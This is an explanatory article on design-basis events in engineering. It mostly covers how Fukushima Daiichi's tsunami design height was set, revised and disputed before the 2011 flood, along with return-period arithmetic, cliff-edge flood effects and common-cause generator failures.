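# Events beyond the design basis: Fukushima Daiichi, the 2021 Texas freeze and the limits of AI safety claims

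## What is a design basis?

A design basis is the stated set of conditions and events that engineers design a system to withstand, and show that it can withstand, such as an earthquake of a certain strength, a flood up to a certain height or air down to a certain temperature. The term comes from nuclear engineering, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adds that the plant must come through those events "without exceeding authorized limits". Anything more severe, or of a kind that the designers left out, is a beyond-design-basis event, and an ordinary safety analysis offers little assurance about such events. In March 2011 one such event, a tsunami far higher than the one assumed in the plant's permit, flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In February 2021 another, a freeze, brought the Texas electricity grid close to collapse. Developers of AI systems now similarly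 define the conditions in which they claim that a system is safe, under names such as "safety envelope".

Engineers have to choose the largest hazard they will design for, because for most natural hazards nobody knows the maximum. Wave height must have a physical limit, but the records are rarely long enough to show what it is, and every extra metre of wall costs money. Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Underpinning the UK Nuclear Design Basis Criterion for Naturally Occurring External Hazards* (2020), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, reports that past the one-in-10,000-year level, the upper estimates grew so severe that designing for them might have ruled out nuclear plants altogether. Early designers did not always set the limit deliberately. According to Peter Ford's history of UK practice, designers in the 1950s and 1960s did not consider earthquakes at all, which left earthquakes outside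 the design basis by default.

Designers then use that number to specify structures and equipment. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026, restates the commission's definition of design bases, which includes the "values chosen for controlling parameters". For a coastal plant, one such parameter is a water level. Designers start from the tsunami or storm surge, add the tide, work out how far the water runs up at that shore, and set the crest of the sea wall, the ground level of the site, or the floor under the pumps some distance above the result. For cold, the parameters are air temperature and wind. They determine how thick the insulation on a water pipe must be and how much power its heating cable needs, and the manufacturer can then put a minimum temperature on the nameplate.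 Once the plant is built, moving the pumps to match a revised wave height takes years, even if a geologist can make the revision in an afternoon.

### Two ways of choosing the number

The older way to set a design basis starts from the historical record. In the United States, Criterion 2 of the federal *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (reprinted by CustomsMobile) requires designers to consider the most severe natural events on record for the site and its surroundings, with enough margin for the "limited accuracy, quantity, and period of time" of the data. Engineers call this approach deterministic because it yields one event to design for, with no probability attached.

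Designing for the worst event on record, plus a margin, is appealing because anyone can check the result against the archives. But planners must judge what counts as the record and how much margin is enough, and they can get either wrong. *Going Beyond the ‘Design-Basis Event’*, a critique published after Fukushima by the Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, describes how the planner of New Orleans's flood defences dropped some historic hurricanes from the calculations as outliers. The method also protects places unevenly. A town with four centuries of parish chronicles and a town with sixty years of tide gauge records can both build for the worst on record and still face very different chances of something worse.

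The alternative starts from a probability. Analysts draw a hazard curve, which shows how many times a year, on average, events exceed a given size. The regulator sets a target frequency, and the designer reads the corresponding wave height or strength of shaking off the curve. In Britain the target is one in 10,000 a year for every natural hazard. Because the curve is uncertain, British designers deliberately use a pessimistic reading, the 84th percentile of the estimates. Frazer-Nash Consultancy suggests that this may give about the same severity as an average reading at one in 100,000 a year.

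Other countries use different cut-offs. Germany uses one in 100,000 for earthquakes, one in 10,000 for floods, and between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 for wind and snow; Finland generally uses one in 100,000. Frazer-Nash Consultancy looked for the reasoning behind such figures, in an international review and then in the national guidance, and found no clear rationale. The British figure does have one. It is set roughly at the limit of what the data can support, and has little to do with how much risk is acceptable. For faults that start inside a plant, the British cut-off is one in 100,000. A consistent cut-off for natural hazards would be the same or stricter, since one flood can cause several faults at once, but the data are too thin to support it.

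In practice regulators mix the two methods. Criterion 2 still applied in August 2026, but by then the NRC also had frequency-based guides for tornadoes, hurricanes and earthquakes. An alternative licensing framework from March 2026 (also reprinted by CustomsMobile) requires site assessments to give hazard frequencies and account for their uncertainties. Frequency-based methods for floods have developed more slowly. In earlier guidance on dam failures, the NRC accepted probabilistic analysis as current practice for earthquakes but noted that no consensus standard existed for floods as rare as one in 10,000 a year.

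The July 2026 proposal goes further, with draft guidance that sorts events by numerical frequency thresholds. Events that start an accident sequence at least once in 10,000 years per reactor would belong to the design basis. Those that occur between once in 10,000 years and once in a million years would count as beyond it and get a lighter analysis. Anything rarer would count as not credible unless another regulation covered it. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards calls the approach viable in a letter to the commission, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), but notes that the thresholds deal only with frequency and suggests adding criteria for consequences. The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

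### Return periods

An event with an annual probability of one in 10,000 has a return period of 10,000 years, which is the average time between events of at least that size. A 100-year storm therefore has a one per cent chance of occurring every year, including the year after a flood, but the phrase misleads people. The Center for Progressive Reform observes that communities often build up behind levees that hold back the 100-year storm because they believe they are safe for a century.

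The arithmetic is short. If T is the return period in years, the chance that any one year passes without an exceedance is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent of one another, the chance that n of them pass without one is (1 − 1/T)^n. The chance of at least one exceedance in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n.

For a plant that runs for 40 years, the formula gives a 3.9% chance of at least one 1,000-year flood (1 − 0.999^40) and a 0.4% chance of at least one 10,000-year flood. The second risk may be acceptable for one plant, but 50 independent sites over the same 40 years add up to 2,000 site-years. Counting only floods and no other hazards, the chance that at least one site has a 10,000-year flood in that time is about 18% (1 − 0.9999^2000).

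The American Nuclear Society argued in *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan* that American plants can withstand the most severe natural events of the last 10,000 years, and so a combination like Fukushima's "should not happen in the United States". The society had in mind an event far beyond the design basis, which is rarer than one slightly beyond it. But the United States has reactors at a little over 50 sites, and even if every site meets that standard exactly, the chance of an event beyond the design basis at one of them within 40 years is about one in six.

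Real sites are also not independent. One earthquake or cold front can hit several plants on the same day, as the 2011 tsunami did. For the same risk at each site, this clustering makes it less likely that any plant's design basis will be exceeded in a given decade, but when that happens, more plants tend to be affected at once.

All of this assumes that T is known, but it seldom is. Suppose a tide gauge has run for 100 years and the sea has never topped 4 metres. If the true chance of topping 4 metres were 3% a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of a century without it happening (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). So at the usual 95% confidence, the record shows only that the return period of a 4-metre sea is longer than about 33 years. Establishing a return period of 10,000 years in the same way would take about 30,000 years of observation.

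Analysts get round this by fitting a curve to the highest level of each year and extending it. They usually use the generalized extreme value distribution, which has location, scale and shape parameters. The shape parameter controls the far tail, but a short record barely constrains it. On a hypothetical coast with a location of 3 metres and a scale of 0.3 metres, shape values of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 put the 50-year level at 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 metres. Analysts with 50 years of data could hardly tell these curves apart, yet the curves put the 10,000-year level at 4.8, 5.8 and 7.5 metres. Frazer-Nash Consultancy notes that such models typically use tens of years of data and leave out the physics that might limit the extreme. Where physics does flatten the curve, the choice between a 10,000-year and a 100,000-year level may matter little.

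### Past the line

A plant can survive a hazard that exceeds its design basis if it has enough margin, which is the distance between the design basis and the level at which the system actually fails. On 11 March 2011, the American Nuclear Society reports, the shaking exceeded the design basis by up to 25% at a few points in Japanese plants, but the safety systems kept working for about an hour, until the tsunami arrived. The permit for Fukushima Daiichi assumed a tsunami height of 5.7 metres. The water reached an estimated 14 to 15 metres, far beyond the plant's margin.

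As shaking gets stronger, the chance that a given component breaks rises smoothly, but a flood does almost no damage to a pump until the water reaches it. Flooding can therefore cause what engineers call a cliff-edge effect, in which a small increase in the hazard causes a very large increase in damage. Frazer-Nash Consultancy and its partners modelled floods at a hypothetical reactor, and their results show several of these effects.

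| Flood height | What the plant loses | Chance of core damage | How often such a flood comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 to 7.6 m | Nothing | None | Once in 35,000 years |
| 7.6 to 8.8 m | Power from the grid | 1 in 109,000 | Once in 17,000 years |
| 8.8 to 10 m | The water that carries away its heat | 1 in 26 | Once in 108,000 years |
| Over 10 m | Every means of preventing damage | Certain | Once in 435,000 years |

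At the 8.8-metre mark, a few more centimetres of floodwater multiply the chance of core damage by about 4,000. The modellers estimated these chances partly by judgement, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Almost all of the risk lies beyond the design basis, and 86% of the risk comes from floods above 10 metres. When the analysts lowered the level at which this jump occurs to 7.8 metres, without changing the design basis, the total risk rose by about 60%. The share from floods between the one-in-10,000 and one-in-100,000 levels rose from 2% to 38%.

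Frazer-Nash Consultancy argues that somebody has to study what lies outside a design basis to know that the design basis covers nearly all of the risk. It therefore rejects the argument that engineers can ignore everything outside because a design basis, by definition, covers whatever safety requires.

Many events outside the design basis involve safeguards that fail together. Designers protect a plant by duplicating its safeguards. If two diesel generators each fail to start one time in 100, and their failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if the flood that cuts off grid power also fills the basement where both generators stand, both will fail every time, and the second adds no protection. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that were assumed to be independent.

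Defence in depth is the broader strategy of using successive layers of protection so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. If water tops the sea wall, watertight doors keep it from the generators; if the doors leak, a pump truck on high ground can still cool the reactor. The IAEA describes five levels: preventing faults, controlling them, coping with accidents, containing severe accidents and limiting the harm from a radioactive release. It also calls the independent effectiveness of the levels a necessary element of defence in depth, but a common cause can disable several levels at once.

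External events, those that start outside the plant, are the typical common cause because they affect the whole site at once and often the power lines and roads around it. In the earthquake model that accompanies the flood study, 58% of the risk of core damage comes from earthquakes that disable both the grid connection and the diesel generators. Engineers call the loss of all alternating-current power a station blackout. Lightning, which strikes one building at a time, was about 10,000 times less dangerous than either flood or earthquake, though other assumptions in the models may explain part of that gap. American rules address the problem only in part. The code reprinted by CustomsMobile treats several failures from one occurrence as a single failure and requires designers to keep natural phenomena from disabling redundant channels of the protection system. But its introduction still lists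 "concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that need further work.

### The implicit design basis of a grid

An electricity grid has no single licensed design basis. Many companies own the power plants, lines and fuel supply, and nobody applies for a permit to run the whole system against a specified worst winter. There is still a limit to the conditions the grid can survive, which depends on the planners' forecast of peak demand, their assumption about how much generating capacity will be out of action at that peak, and the temperature ratings of the equipment. The weakest part sets the temperature limit, so a turbine that can run at −20 °C will stop at −8 °C if water freezes in an unheated pipe to one of its pressure sensors.

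Suppose a region has 100 power plants of one gigawatt each. Planners expect a winter peak of 80 gigawatts and ten plants out of service, which leaves ten gigawatts to spare. A colder day than they planned for raises demand to 85 gigawatts and stops 25 plants. The region is now ten gigawatts short, so the operator has to cut off some customers to keep demand within supply, which is called load shedding. A planner who assumed that each plant had an independent one-in-ten chance of being out would have estimated the chance of losing 25 or more at about one in 76,000. But in a hard freeze the failures are not independent, and they come when people most need heat, as happened in Texas in 2021.

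## How was the tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi set and disputed?

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner and operator of Fukushima Daiichi, obtained permits for the plant's six reactors between 1966 and 1972 on the assumption that a tsunami there would rise to 3.122 metres. From 2002 onwards, TEPCO recalculated the height several times, producing estimates ranging from 4.7 metres to more than 15 metres.

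Part of that spread reflects disagreement about earthquakes, but the figures also measure two different things. Some are the height of the water at the shore, and others are the inundation height, which is the level the water reaches on the site itself. The inundation height can be much higher because moving water piles up when it runs into a slope or a building. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of 10.2 metres at the shore, only slightly above ground 10 metres high, would flood part of the site to a level of 15.7 metres.

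*Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), by a committee of the US National Research Council, and the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) both set out the sequence of estimates. All heights, including ground heights, are measured from a reference level at the port of Onahama, about 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the shore | Inundation height | TEPCO's response |
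|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Tide level during the 1960 Chile tsunami | 3.122 m | None given | Used it for the permits |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 m | Below the main ground level | Raised seawater pumps |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 m and about 5 m | None given | No change |
| 2008 | Trial calculation, magnitude 8.2 earthquake at the trench | 8.4 to 10.2 m | 13.7 m (north), 15.7 m (south) | Asked for more study |
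| 2008 | Trial calculation, model of the 869 Jogan tsunami | 8.7 to 9.2 m | Main ground stays dry | Asked for more study, surveyed sediments |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method, newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | None given | Raised seawater pumps again |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 m | 15.5 m | |

The legal design basis for tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi was still 3.122 metres on the day of the accident. The 5.7 metres that people often quote as the permit figure was TEPCO's own later estimate. TEPCO made its reassessments voluntarily, so they never entered the licensing documents.

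### Cutting down the bluff

The site was originally a coastal bluff 30 to 35 metres high. TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of soil and rock to build Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres, and built Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres. It put the pumps that draw in seawater for cooling on a strip beside the harbour, at 4 metres.

Lowering the bluff required more digging, but it reduced the height to which seawater had to be pumped to cool the plant, which meant smaller pumps and a smaller electricity bill every year. It also made heavy components easier to deliver by ship and let the builders reach firm rock for the foundations. Based on TEPCO's later interviews with former employees, the IAEA concludes that the cost of cooling water was probably the main reason. The planners believed, from the historical record, that flooding posed no danger at 10 metres.

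TEPCO based its design tsunami on a single tide level. In May 1960 the largest earthquake ever measured, off Chile, sent a tsunami across the Pacific that raised the water at Onahama, some 50 kilometres south of the plant, to 3.122 metres. TEPCO adopted that level to the millimetre, a precision that the National Research Council dismisses as meaningless for tsunamis. The company's permit application also listed a 7.94-metre typhoon wave from 1965, more than twice the height of the design tsunami, but TEPCO counted on its breakwaters to keep wind waves in the harbour below 4 metres.

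Designers in the 1960s normally relied on historical records, but those in other countries usually made up for short records by raising the largest known magnitude and moving the earthquake to the point nearest the site. The IAEA finds no such allowance in TEPCO's figure. It also argues that a magnitude 9 earthquake was conceivable at the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under north-eastern Japan, because giant earthquakes had struck similar Pacific coasts in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964. That argument relies partly on hindsight, since seismologists introduced the scale that properly measures such earthquakes only in the late 1970s, and when construction began at Fukushima they expected none above about magnitude 8.5. This helps excuse the first permit, but it is a weaker excuse for the following decades, when no Japanese law required TEPCO to review the figure and the company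 did not do so until 2002.

### The civil engineers' method

In February 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a standard method, *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan*. Analysts first simulate a known historical tsunami to check that their model of the seabed and waves reproduces the recorded heights. They then take a standard earthquake for each source area and vary its position, depth and angle within a reasonable range, simulating each variation. The simulation with the highest water at the plant becomes the "design tsunami", to which they add the tide. They also look for the lowest water, since a retreating sea can leave the cooling pumps dry. Finally, they check that the result exceeds the historical tsunamis at the site.

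The method's weak point was its list of source areas. It divided the sea floor off eastern Japan into eight segments and assigned each a maximum earthquake based on one that had already happened there. TEPCO ran 145 simulations, shifting and tilting these standard earthquakes. The highest tsunami, 5.7 metres at the shore, came from a segment off Fukushima where a magnitude 7.9 earthquake had struck in 1938, which the analysts rounded up to 8. But no segment covered the part of the trench directly off the plant, because nobody knew of a large earthquake there, so none of the simulations could include one.

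JSCE reported that its design tsunamis were, on average, twice as high as the historical ones. On a coast with small recorded tsunamis, however, twice the record is still small. The method also allowed analysts to leave a historical tsunami out of part of the final check if no one had recorded its height near the site. This was reasonable, since there would be nothing to compare, but it made the check easiest to pass where there was the least evidence. The same method gave 13.6 metres at Onagawa, a plant on higher ground about 120 kilometres to the north, where the record included much larger tsunamis.

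TEPCO responded to the 5.7-metre estimate by raising seawater pumps or only their motors; the IAEA could not establish which. The regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), accepted the method as adequate but never asked for a reassessment and did not review the one that produced this estimate. The estimate had nearly doubled, and the earthquake judged most threatening was now off Japan instead of Chile, but NISA acted on neither change before the accident.

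JSCE's revised edition, *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016), admits that the 2002 method took the largest recorded tsunami as its benchmark. JSCE had assumed that users would add new knowledge as it appeared, and some appeared soon after the 2002 method was published.

### An earthquake anywhere along the trench

On 31 July 2002, less than six months after the engineers published their method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion released *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について* (2002), a long-term evaluation of earthquakes off north-eastern Japan. Seismologists treated the zone beside the trench as one strip about 800 kilometres long. Unlike the engineers, they concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along it, including in the gap off Fukushima.

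They meant a "tsunami earthquake", in which the fault slips unusually slowly, so people on land feel little shaking but the tsunami is as large as a much stronger earthquake would usually cause. The best-known example, in 1896, killed about 22,000 people on the Sanriku coast, north of Fukushima. The magnitude of 8.2 is therefore a tsunami magnitude, which seismologists calculate from wave heights.

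The probability was based on three earthquakes of this class, which had struck the strip in 1611, 1677 and 1896. Three in about 400 years is an average of one every 133 years. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or about 20%. A single rupture is about 200 kilometres long, a quarter of the strip, so any given stretch should have one roughly every 530 years, which gives a chance of about 6% in 30 years.

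With only three events, the seismologists could not show that the same place had ruptured twice or that such earthquakes were limited to Sanriku. The plate boundary also has the same structure along the whole trench, so they decided against drawing boundaries. The civil engineers had looked at the same gap in the record and assigned no such earthquake to the segment.

The introduction to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's assessment warns that records of past earthquakes are insufficient, that the probabilities and magnitudes contain errors, and that disaster planners should bear this in mind. Some researchers also placed the 1677 earthquake closer to land. Even so, an event with a return period of 530 years on a given stretch is about 19 times as frequent as the one-in-10,000-year hazard that British plants must withstand. Not every such earthquake would flood Fukushima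 Daiichi, but the possibility of flooding would fall outside an ordinary nuclear design basis only if the estimated frequency were far too high.

Other officials disagreed with the evaluation, and Japanese courts later had to judge its reliability. According to the IAEA, the Central Disaster Management Council, a body of the Cabinet Office, discussed it in 2007 and decided not to plan for a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima. The council doubted that planners could assume a source where no earthquake had occurred before. TEPCO's timeline, *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, gives the company's position that there was no source model for that part of the trench and that JSCE would take up the question in its work on probabilities.

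### The 2006 probability estimate

In July 2006, Sakai and other TEPCO analysts presented a paper from that work, *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*, at a nuclear engineering conference. They wrote in the abstract that a tsunami may exceed the design height because so much about tsunamis is uncertain. They calculated hazard curves for tsunami height instead of a single worst case.

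The paper used a logic tree to handle disagreements between experts. Each open question, such as how large an earthquake a segment can produce, becomes a fork, and each answer becomes a branch weighted by how plausible experts find it. Every path through the tree yields its own hazard curve, and the spread of the curves shows how uncertain the result is. The paper gave the average and several percentiles from the 5th to the 95th. *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*, by Annaka, Satake and colleagues, describes the same technique and notes that analysts commonly used probabilities for earthquakes but rarely for tsunamis.

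The estimated average chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi was between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. TEPCO regarded the calculation as a trial of the method and did not treat the result as the real frequency. Taken at face value, the estimate would have put such a tsunami outside the design basis in Britain.

The 2006 estimate of how often a tsunami would top 10 metres at the plant was almost certainly far too low. After 2011 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion counted five tsunamis in the past 2,500 years that had flooded the region as widely as the one in 2011, at average intervals of about 600 years. Even if only one in ten of these topped 10 metres at the plant, the frequency would be one in 6,000 years, some 17 times the upper figure from 2006. Japan's later regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), has since repeated the exercise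 for a point off Fukushima, as if on the day before the disaster. Newer models of the source gave a higher frequency than conventional ones for a tsunami as high as the one in 2011. A logic tree gives weight only to the possibilities that experts include, so an earthquake they leave out adds nothing to the estimated frequency.

### The 2008 trial calculation

In 2008 TEPCO finally assumed a large earthquake at the trench off Fukushima in its tsunami calculations. A national guideline revised in 2006 had led NISA to order a review of earthquake safety at every plant, and TEPCO planned to cover tsunamis in its final report. Its analysts kept the civil engineers' method and changed only the assumed earthquake. The government evaluation did not specify a fault model, so the analysts took an existing model of the 1896 Sanriku earthquake and moved it south.

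The height at the shore came to between 8.4 and 9.3 metres in front of Units 1 to 4 and 10.2 metres in front of Units 5 and 6. On land, the water reached 13.7 metres at the northern end of the site and 15.7 metres at the southern end, covering the 10-metre-high ground there with nearly 6 metres of water.

TEPCO's calculation came close to the actual inundation height of 15.5 metres in 2011, as critics often point out. It was less accurate at the shore, where it predicted a maximum of 10.2 metres and the water reached 13.1. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake also released about 11 times as much energy as the magnitude 8.3 earthquake in TEPCO's model, and it broke a much longer stretch of the fault. So the match was partly luck, and TEPCO was correct when it argued afterwards that nobody had predicted the earthquake that occurred. But this hardly matters for the plant, because the calculation had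 shown that a considerably smaller earthquake, of a kind that government seismologists thought possible, would be enough to flood it.

### The tsunami of 869

TEPCO's second trial calculation, in December 2008, concerned the Jogan tsunami, which struck the Sendai plain, north of the plant, in 869 and is named after the Japanese era. Court chronicles describe it. Large tsunamis also carry sand and mud far inland and leave them in a layer that later soil covers. Geologists can map these layers to estimate how far the water came, then test which earthquakes could have caused flooding that far inland.

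Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) write in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that a standard catalogue from 1974 listed the Jogan tsunami among the largest in Japan, with an estimated magnitude of 8.6 and references to 19 earlier studies. They were responding to some defenders of TEPCO who had said that no one had documented the tsunami before 2001. Research from 2001 onward added detail. In 2001, Minoura and colleagues suggested that tsunamis on this scale return every 800 to 1,100 years. The estimated source also moved closer to the plant. Researchers in 1990 had placed it off Sanriku; Minoura's group placed it off Miyagi, the prefecture just north of Fukushima; and in 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake and colleagues proposed a rupture that extended from Miyagi to Fukushima.

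Satake sent TEPCO a draft of that work in 2008. Using his model of a magnitude 8.4 earthquake, the company calculated tsunami heights of 8.7 to 9.2 metres at the shore. The water would not have reached the main site, but it would have covered the seawater pumps that the reactors needed to remove their heat, which stood on a strip of ground at an elevation of 4 metres.

Satake himself had said that the source needed more evidence, and between November 2009 and March 2010 TEPCO looked for it at five places along the coast. Two places north of the plant had tsunami deposits, with reported levels of up to 4 metres, and three to the south had none. TEPCO considered the results inconsistent with Satake's model and proposed further surveys. The missing deposits were weak evidence of safety. TEPCO had removed a high cliff from the plant site, and Synolakis and Kânoğlu relate that a seismologist on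 the official investigation committee later remarked that the site naturally had no record of great tsunami damage, because the cliff had stood there.

At a public hearing of a government committee in June 2009, before the survey began, a senior geologist from a government-affiliated laboratory used the Jogan data to warn of large tsunamis. The hearing dealt with TEPCO's interim report on earthquake safety, which did not yet cover tsunamis. According to TEPCO, NISA evaluated that report in July and called for an appropriate response once the Jogan research had produced results, which left the timing open. By the end of 2010 TEPCO had submitted reports for three of the reactors, but these still lacked a tsunami assessment, which it planned to complete by 2016.

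### Why TEPCO did not act on the 2008 results

TEPCO did not protect the site against the new heights. In 2009, it and other utilities asked JSCE to review the source models, which was due to take about three years, with a new method to follow in 2013. Meanwhile, TEPCO went back to the 2002 method with better data on the seabed and tides, obtained a height of 6.1 metres, and raised its pumps to match. In August 2010, it set up an internal group to study how to reduce the impact of a tsunami.

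TEPCO's staff gave the National Research Council three reasons for taking no immediate measures:

1. There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima.
2. Neither JSCE nor government agencies considered that a large tsunami source lay there.
3. Researchers had not yet determined the source of the Jogan tsunami, and more surveys of deposits were necessary.

The lack of a recorded earthquake of this kind off Fukushima is weak evidence against the government seismologists' view. Even if they were right, and a given stretch of the trench has one every 530 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 400 years is e^(−400/530), or about 47%.

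TEPCO could support its second reason by citing the engineers, the Central Disaster Management Council and the disaster plans of two prefectures. But the body that had proposed the earthquake was also part of the government, so TEPCO could fairly say only that official opinion was divided. The third reason was true but applied only to the Jogan calculation, and the 15.7-metre estimate came from the other one. The IAEA accepts that experts will disagree about such hazards, but argues that when a revised estimate exceeds earlier ones, an operator should take interim measures while it investigates.

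The US committee found the delay "puzzling", because TEPCO was not generally slow to act. It had raised pumps after both estimates from the standard method. Soon after an earthquake shook another of its plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in July 2007, the company gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-fighting system that could also inject water into the reactors, both of which helped in 2011.

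Regulatory pressure may partly explain why TEPCO treated earthquake and tsunami hazards differently. NISA had ordered operators to recheck earthquake hazards, while the 2006 guideline dealt with tsunamis only in general terms and contained no criteria for them. The 2007 earthquake had also actually struck a TEPCO plant, whereas the 2008 tsunami estimate was only a calculation, and the authorities TEPCO usually relied on rejected its central assumption.

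A new sea wall might have required rebuilding the harbour front. The National Research Council lists easier options, such as sealing the entrances to buildings, raising the diesel generators, batteries and switchgear, or keeping spare equipment on higher ground. It says these might not have been enough in 2011, though they could have reduced the damage and bought time. Synolakis and Kânoğlu call this caution "probably wrong" and argue that generators 6 metres above the main ground level would probably have survived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. This may be too confident, because the water disabled more than the generators. But the price they give is far below that of a sea wall, which weakens the case for waiting until 2013.

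### TEPCO's last study

On 26 November 2010 TEPCO presented another analysis at an international symposium in Japan. The company had apparently rechecked the plant because an earthquake off Chile that February sent a small tsunami across the Pacific. It reported a maximum water level of 5.7 metres, from a 4.4-metre tsunami and 1.3 metres of tide, and said it had "confirmed the safety of the nuclear plants". Two years earlier, TEPCO analysts had calculated an inundation height of 15.7 metres.

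The tsunami specialists Synolakis and Kânoğlu examined this study in detail. Their main objection is that, for nearby sources, TEPCO appears to have considered only variations on a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, when the region's history called for at least 8.2. They follow the seismologist Masataka Ando, who had concluded decades earlier from Japanese earthquakes that large ruptures along a plate boundary do not simply repeat, so the last one on record may not be the largest possible. The safest practice is to assume that the biggest known event can happen anywhere along the coast. They also say that TEPCO used magnitude 7.5 for its 5.7-metre estimate after 2002, whereas the IAEA gives magnitude 8 for the dominant source, but neither account includes the large earthquake at the trench.

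Their second criticism is that TEPCO's simulation was too coarse near the plant. A tsunami model divides the sea into cells and calculates one water level for each. TEPCO used smaller cells towards the coast, down to 20 metres. The harbour at Fukushima Daiichi measured about 535 by 685 metres, so it was only about 27 cells wide, and a breakwater narrower than a cell could be left out of the model. In the same year, other modellers used 2-metre cells for a Greek harbour of similar size.

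TEPCO also seems to have stopped the calculation at the waterline. It took the highest level near the shore as the highest level anywhere, although a long wave that meets a vertical wall can climb to more than twice its original height. Synolakis and Kânoğlu also find it odd that a magnitude 9.5 earthquake off Chile and a magnitude 7.5 earthquake just offshore gave practically the same result. They point out that waves from other parts of the Pacific rim could be up to three times as high off Fukushima as those from the 2010 Chilean earthquake.

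The choice of earthquake was a more serious fault than the coarse cells. The 2008 calculation also used the civil engineers' method, but it produced an alarming result once the analysts assumed a different earthquake. With a magnitude 7.5 source, finer cells would mostly have given a more precise but still wrong result. Synolakis and Kânoğlu similarly complain that tsunami modellers since the accident have refined the physics of the waves while paying too little attention to the choice of earthquake.

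In February 2011 NISA extended the operating permit of Unit 1 by ten years. On 7 March, four days before the tsunami, TEPCO reported to the agency on its tsunami work. Synolakis and Kânoğlu say that NISA first received the 2009 estimate of 6.1 metres in this report, while TEPCO's timeline lists a briefing that month beside the entries on its Jogan survey.

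## What happened when the tsunami exceeded that height?

The three reactors that were running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down nearly 50 minutes before the tsunami struck. Their fuel still melted, because a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive fragments, whose decay produces heat that control rods cannot stop. This decay heat is about 6% of full power at shutdown, roughly 1% after an hour and a little under 0.5% after a day.

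Unit 1, the smallest reactor on the site, produced about 1,400 megawatts of heat at full power. Even one per cent of that is 14 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, its level drops until the fuel is uncovered, overheats and melts. Operators therefore have to keep adding water and removing heat for days. At Fukushima Daiichi, nearly every way of doing this needed electricity, if only to open a valve or read a gauge.

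### Fifty minutes of normal operation

The earthquake began at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Within about a minute, sensors detected the shaking and triggered the automatic shutdown of Units 1, 2 and 3. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor. Units 5 and 6 were shut down for inspection but still had fuel in their cores.

The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid. Seven power lines led to the site, one of them out of service for maintenance. According to the IAEA, six of the seven came from the same substation, and up to four shared the same pylons. The collapse of a single pylon cut both lines to Units 5 and 6. Engineers had built the lines and switchyards to general industrial earthquake standards, which were lower than those for the reactors' safety equipment. They accepted that an earthquake might cut the grid connection and relied on diesel generators to supply power if it did. Of the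 plant's 13 generators, 12 started as designed, and the other was under inspection.

Three minutes after the earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency predicted a 3-metre tsunami for Fukushima Prefecture. It raised the figure to 6 metres at 15:15 and to more than 10 metres at 15:30, after the first wave had arrived. According to the National Research Council, the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, learned of the first two warnings from television. He moved workers away from the shore and worried about the seawater pumps.

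A second, much larger wave followed. TEPCO's *Arrival times of tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station site* reconstructs its arrival from an offshore wave gauge, 44 photographs and the plant's computer records, after correcting for a camera clock that ran about seven minutes fast. By about 15:36:17, large amounts of water were flowing over the 10-metre ground. Half a minute later, tanks there were underwater. Two of Unit 2's seawater pumps, down by the harbour, stopped at 15:36:58. One of the unit's generators stopped at 15:37:40 and the other at 15:40:38.

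These failures occurred in order from the shore inland, which suggests that the flood, rather than the earthquake, disabled the generators. TEPCO has an interest in that conclusion, because earthquake damage would have cast doubt on the design of its other plants, but the IAEA also found no sign that the earthquake had damaged the generators. The flood arrived before workers could finish checking the plant for earthquake damage.

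The water around Units 1 to 4 was up to 5.5 metres deep. It entered the buildings through doors, equipment hatches, the openings around pipes and cables, and the diesel engines' air-intake louvres. It then ran down into the basements, which held much of the electrical equipment.

### How one flood disabled 12 generators

The flood put 12 of the 13 diesel generators out of action, but only some of them were actually under water:

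- Six stood in the turbine building basements of Units 1 to 4, which flooded. One of these was the generator under inspection.
- Two air-cooled generators, serving Units 2 and 4, stayed dry on the ground floor of another building, but their switchboards were in its basement.
- The two at Unit 5 came through undamaged, but flooding disabled switchgear or other equipment on which they depended.
- Two at Unit 6 needed seawater for cooling, and the wave had submerged the motors of the seawater pumps.

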